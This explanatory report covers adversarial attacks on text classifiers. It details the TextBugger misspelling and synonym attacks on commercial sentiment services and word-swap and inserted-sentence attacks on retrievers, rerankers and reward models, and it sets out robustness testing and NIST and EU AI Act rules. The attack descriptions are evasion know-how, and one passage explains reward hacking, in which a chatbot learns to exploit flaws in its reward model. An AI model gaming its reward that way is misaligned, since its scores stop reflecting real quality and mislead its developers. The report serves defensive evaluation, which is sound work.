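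Known cases suggest that real attackers prefer simple methods. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, describes a study of a commercial detector of phishing web pages. The researchers found 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 samples that the detector had marked as uncertain. The attackers had used basic image edits such as cropping, with no sign of an optimised search. The sample leaves out pages that the detector confidently passed as harmless, so the study could have missed more skilled attackers.

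### Commercial sentiment services

In *TextBugger*, Li, Ji and colleagues (2019) attacked nine online sentiment services, including those of Google, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon. They also attacked fastText, a Facebook model that they ran themselves. Their attack needs prediction scores but no knowledge of the model. It submits each sentence of a review separately to find those that most strongly support the current label, then ranks the words in those sentences by deleting them one at a time.

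For each important word, the attack tries five edits. Four misspell the word by inserting a space, deleting a letter, swapping two letters, or replacing a character with one that looks similar or is nearby on the keyboard. The fifth replaces the word with a close neighbour in a set of word vectors. The attack keeps the edit that lowers the correct label's score the most, and fails if the similarity between the edited and original texts falls to 0.8.

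The table gives the results on IMDB. Accuracy after the attack is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Service or model | Accuracy before | Success rate | Accuracy after | Words changed | Success rate after spell-checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 85.3% | 70.1% | 25.5% | 1.9% | 22.2% |
| IBM Watson | 89.6% | 97.1% | 2.6% | 8.6% | 27.1% |
| Microsoft Azure | 89.6% | 100% | 0% | 5.7% | 32.2% |
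| Amazon AWS | 75.3% | 100% | 0% | 1.2% | 20.8% |
| Facebook fastText | 86.7% | 85.4% | 12.7% | 5.0% | 21.1% |
| ParallelDots | 63.5% | 92.0% | 5.1% | 2.2% | |
| TheySay | 86.0% | 94.3% | 4.9% | 4.1% | |
| Aylien | 70.0% | 90.0% | 7.0% | 1.4% | |
| TextProcessing | 81.7% | 97.2% | 2.3% | 8.9% | |
| Mashape | 88.0% | 65.7% | 30.2% | 6.1% | |

The attack needed the fewest edits against Amazon's service, about three in a review of average length. *Poster*, a two-page summary of the same work by Li, Ji and colleagues, includes a review that the service scored as 100% negative. After the attack changed "Unfortunately" to "Unf0rtunately", "terrible" to "terrib1e" and "weak" to "wea k", the service scored the review as 89% positive.

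Li and colleagues attribute such flips to the limited dictionaries of text classifiers. A misspelt "terrible" is not in the dictionary, so the classifier loses the word's weight, though a person can still read it. A synonym usually keeps some of that weight. The providers kept their models secret, so outsiders could not check whether each service worked this way. BERT and large language models split unfamiliar words into fragments instead, so they may respond differently.

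These success rates mostly measure the effect of misspellings. Word swaps were among the edits the attack used least often, so the table doesn't show how well a pure synonym attack would have worked. The replacement words also came from GloVe, a set of word vectors that haven't been adjusted to push antonyms apart, so some swaps may have reversed the meaning. But most edited texts kept their original label for human readers. In Li and colleagues' test on a mix of film reviews and online comments, 297 crowdworkers correctly labeled 95.5% of the originals and 94.9% of the edited texts.

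A Microsoft spell-checker lowered the attack's success rate to between 21% and 32% on the five systems in the last column, but it corrected fewer than a tenth of the word swaps. Li and colleagues point out that an attacker could respond by using more word swaps, so one who knew about the checker could probably succeed more often.

The researchers also tested edits made against their own models, which requires no search on the service being attacked. On IMDB, these edits fooled the four large providers' services and fastText between 14.5% and 31.4% of the time. The range for Amazon's service was 19.0% to 25.1%, but it also mislabelled 24.7% of unedited reviews. If the rates include reviews that it would have mislabelled anyway, the transferred edits may have had almost no effect on it.

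The companies told Li and colleagues that they would fix the problem in their next versions, so the results describe the services as they were in 2018 and don't show how later versions would perform. Researchers have also evaded commercial content filters in tests, including filters for abusive comments and email.

### Average and worst-case accuracy

A test set measures how often a classifier is right on texts that nobody has chosen to mislead it. An attacker exploits the gap between two quantities:

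average accuracy = the share of reviews *x* for which F(x) = y

worst-case accuracy = the share of reviews *x* for which F(x′) = y for every permitted version x′

Here F is the classifier and *y* is the correct label. The unedited review is one of the permitted versions, so worst-case accuracy cannot exceed average accuracy. Accuracy after an attack is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy, and certified accuracy is a lower limit.

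For the commercial services, average accuracy was a poor guide to the worst case. IBM's and Microsoft's were the most accurate on unedited reviews, at 89.6% each, but the attack reduced their accuracy to 2.6% and 0%, respectively. Mashape's fell from 88.0% to 30.2%. A customer who chose by test accuracy alone would have picked IBM's or Microsoft's service, even though Mashape's withstood this attack best.

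How much a few misclassified messages matter depends on how the labels are used. If 100 out of 10,000 customer messages are complaints disguised as positive messages, they can change the measured share of positive messages by at most one percentage point, so a chart of the monthly trend would look almost the same. But if a filter lets 100 fraudulent messages through, 100 people may receive them, however many other messages it labelled correctly.

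An operator often can't maximise both accuracy and robustness. Vassilev and colleagues report that systems optimised only for accuracy tend to be less robust, and that optimising for robustness may reduce accuracy. They recommend comparing settings on both measures and discarding a setting if another is better on one measure and at least as good on the other. Economists call the remaining settings the Pareto front.

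In the random-vote classifiers of Ye and colleagues, for example, perturbation sets of 50 words did better than sets of 20 on both measures, so there was no reason to use 20. Sets of 100 words gave higher certified accuracy than sets of 50 but slightly lower accuracy on unedited reviews. Both 50 and 100 are on the front, so the choice between them depends on how likely the operator thinks an attack is.

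### Models that rank or grade texts

Search engines and chatbot developers also use models that turn a text into a score. A retriever selects passages that might answer a query, and a reranker puts them in order. A reward model scores a chatbot's answers, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. Tamber and colleagues tested all three in a February 2026 study. The retriever was about the size of BERT, the reranker had 0.6 billion parameters, and the reward model in the main tests had 3 billion.

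Their word-swap attack starts from a text that should score low, such as a passage irrelevant to the query or an answer that people had rejected. A masked language model suggests replacement words, and the search runs for up to 512 rounds. The attack succeeds if the irrelevant passage ranks first or the rejected answer outscores the better one. In a separate test, the researchers inserted an unrelated sentence into a relevant passage or a good answer and counted any resulting rise in the text's score as an error.

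Researchers compared ordinary training with a combination of four kinds of adversarial training, which used scrambled or misspelt texts, HotFlip's token swaps, small shifts in the word vectors, and inserted text. The average number of rounds counts each failed attack as 512 rounds.

| Model | Training | Success of word swaps | Average rounds | Score rose after unrelated sentence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
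| Retriever | Ordinary | 100% | 33.9 | 31.2% |
| Retriever | Combined | 100% | 44.0 | 10.4% |
| Reranker | Ordinary | 93.8% | 87.6 | 21.1% |
| Reranker | Combined | 92.4% | 116 | 0.32% |
| Reward model | Ordinary | 99.3% | 48.6 | 2.33% |
| Reward model | Combined | 97.0% | 83.1 | 0.03% |

Combined training slowed word-swap attacks but barely reduced their success. It worked much better against inserted sentences. It had little effect on performance on ordinary inputs, which rose by 0.7 points for the retriever and 0.9 for the reranker, and fell by 0.4 for the reward model.

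Training against one kind of attack often gave little protection against another. A reranker trained only on inserted text raised its score for an unrelated sentence in 0.2% of cases, but it became easier to attack by swapping words: HotFlip needed 52 rounds on average instead of 62. The reward model was an exception, because training on inserted text also slowed word swaps, from 48.6 rounds to 73.5. An operator who has tested a classifier only with synonyms therefore can't assume that it will resist added sentences.

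The success rates Tamber and colleagues report for their attack may include some cases where the higher score was justified. The attack had no limit on changes in meaning and often made dozens of edits, so it could have inserted the subject of the query into an irrelevant passage or corrected a wrong figure in a rejected answer. They argue that scoring models make errors easy to identify because an irrelevant passage should never rank first, but this holds only if the passage is still irrelevant after the edits.

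Training a chatbot with a reward model works like a persistent attack on the reward model. The chatbot produces many answers, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more frequent. If some answers score well for reasons unrelated to their quality, the chatbot will tend to produce more of them, which researchers call reward hacking. This happens without anyone intending an attack, because the training process already includes the access and repeated queries an attacker would need.

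To test whether a more robust reward model helps, Tamber and colleagues trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B with ordinary and adversarially trained reward models. They then used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as a judge to compare the chatbots' answers. With the stronger of two limits on how far the chatbot could move from its starting point, the judge rated the chatbot trained with the medium-strength robust reward model better in 46.1% of comparisons and the one trained with the ordinary reward model better in 39.9%. With the weaker limit, the figures were 46.3% and 42.6%. The rest were ties. The robust reward models also kept the chatbots closer to their starting point, which is consistent with less reward hacking. The improvement is small, and the judge is also a model that grades text, so it may share some of the reward models' weaknesses.

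### How to test a classifier

An operator who wants to know how a review classifier would hold up can combine the lessons of these experiments into one procedure.

1. **Fix the rules first.** Decide which words the attack may insert, how similar they must be to the originals, how much of the text it may change and how many queries it may send. Use the same rules for every classifier in the comparison, and report success at several query budgets.
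2. **Measure ordinary accuracy.** Attack only the texts that the classifier labels correctly, and count the attacks that fail as well as those that succeed.
3. **Ask people about the edits.** Have some readers label edited and unedited texts without telling them which is which. Show other readers the two versions side by side, with the changes marked, and ask whether the meaning is the same.
4. **Attack the complete system.** If a spell-checker or a random vote is part of the defence, the attacker's queries must pass through it too.
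5. **Reverse the meaning.** Change reviews so that the correct label becomes the opposite one, and check that the classifier's answer changes.

A hypothetical example shows why step 3 matters. A classifier labels 900 out of 1,000 reviews correctly, and the attack flips 600 of them, a success rate of 67%. Readers then check a random 200 of the 600 edited reviews. They give 160 the original label and judge that 50 kept their original meaning. If these shares hold for all 600, the attack caused a clear error on 480 reviews, or 53% of the 900, but preserved the meaning in only 150, or 17%. The operator should report all three percentages. With 200 texts, the 80% share of preserved labels has a margin of error of nearly six points. The operator can use the readers' mistakes on unedited texts to estimate how much of the remaining 20% might be misreading.

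Step 4 is easy to neglect because it requires the designers of a defence to try to break it. Vassilev and colleagues recommend doing so, and describe a long history of defences that withstood weak attacks but failed against better ones. One team got past 13 published defences by designing attacks specifically for them. For a classifier behind a spell-checker, a suitable attack would include word swaps that the checker does not change. If the defence gives random answers, the attacker should be able to repeat a query and average the scores.

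Without step 5, a classifier that labels every review negative could get a perfect result, because its answer never changes and so no synonym attack on a negative review can succeed. But it would give the wrong label if someone rewrote the review as praise. Training against synonym substitutions can cause a milder form of this fault. Chen and colleagues found that it made their models more likely to overlook antonyms.

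### What NIST and the EU ask for

NIST's taxonomy is voluntary and creates no legal duties. It gives developers a common vocabulary, such as "decision-based" for hard-label attacks. According to the taxonomy, the most promising defences are adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification, but these can reduce accuracy or require more computation.

Vassilev and colleagues complain that a lack of reliable benchmarks makes published results "routinely incomparable". They want researchers to measure accuracy, robustness and other properties together, and to consider attacks nobody has tried. They add that, because most defences come without a proof, organisations may need safeguards beyond testing when they rely on a model for important decisions. They don't recommend how much risk to accept, because that depends on the use.

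Article 15 of the EU AI Act is binding, but only for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their life, and the provider must state their accuracy in the instructions for use. Where appropriate, the security measures must address inputs designed to make a model err, including adversarial examples. The article sets no minimum accuracy under attack and doesn't prescribe a test. A provider that reports a high average accuracy would therefore still have to decide which attacks to test and how much robustness is appropriate.

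Annex III of the Act lists one group of high-risk systems, in areas such as education, employment, essential services and law enforcement. A model that filters job applications or grades exam answers can fall into this group. Film-review classifiers and spam filters are not on the list. Emotion recognition is, but the Act defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data, which excludes analysing the sentiment of a written review. The other group covers AI in products that are already subject to certain EU safety laws and need an independent safety assessment.

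The rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending law that came into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The new timetable covers sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter, which include Article 15, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The obligations now apply to Annex III systems from 2 December 2027 and to the product group from 2 August 2028.
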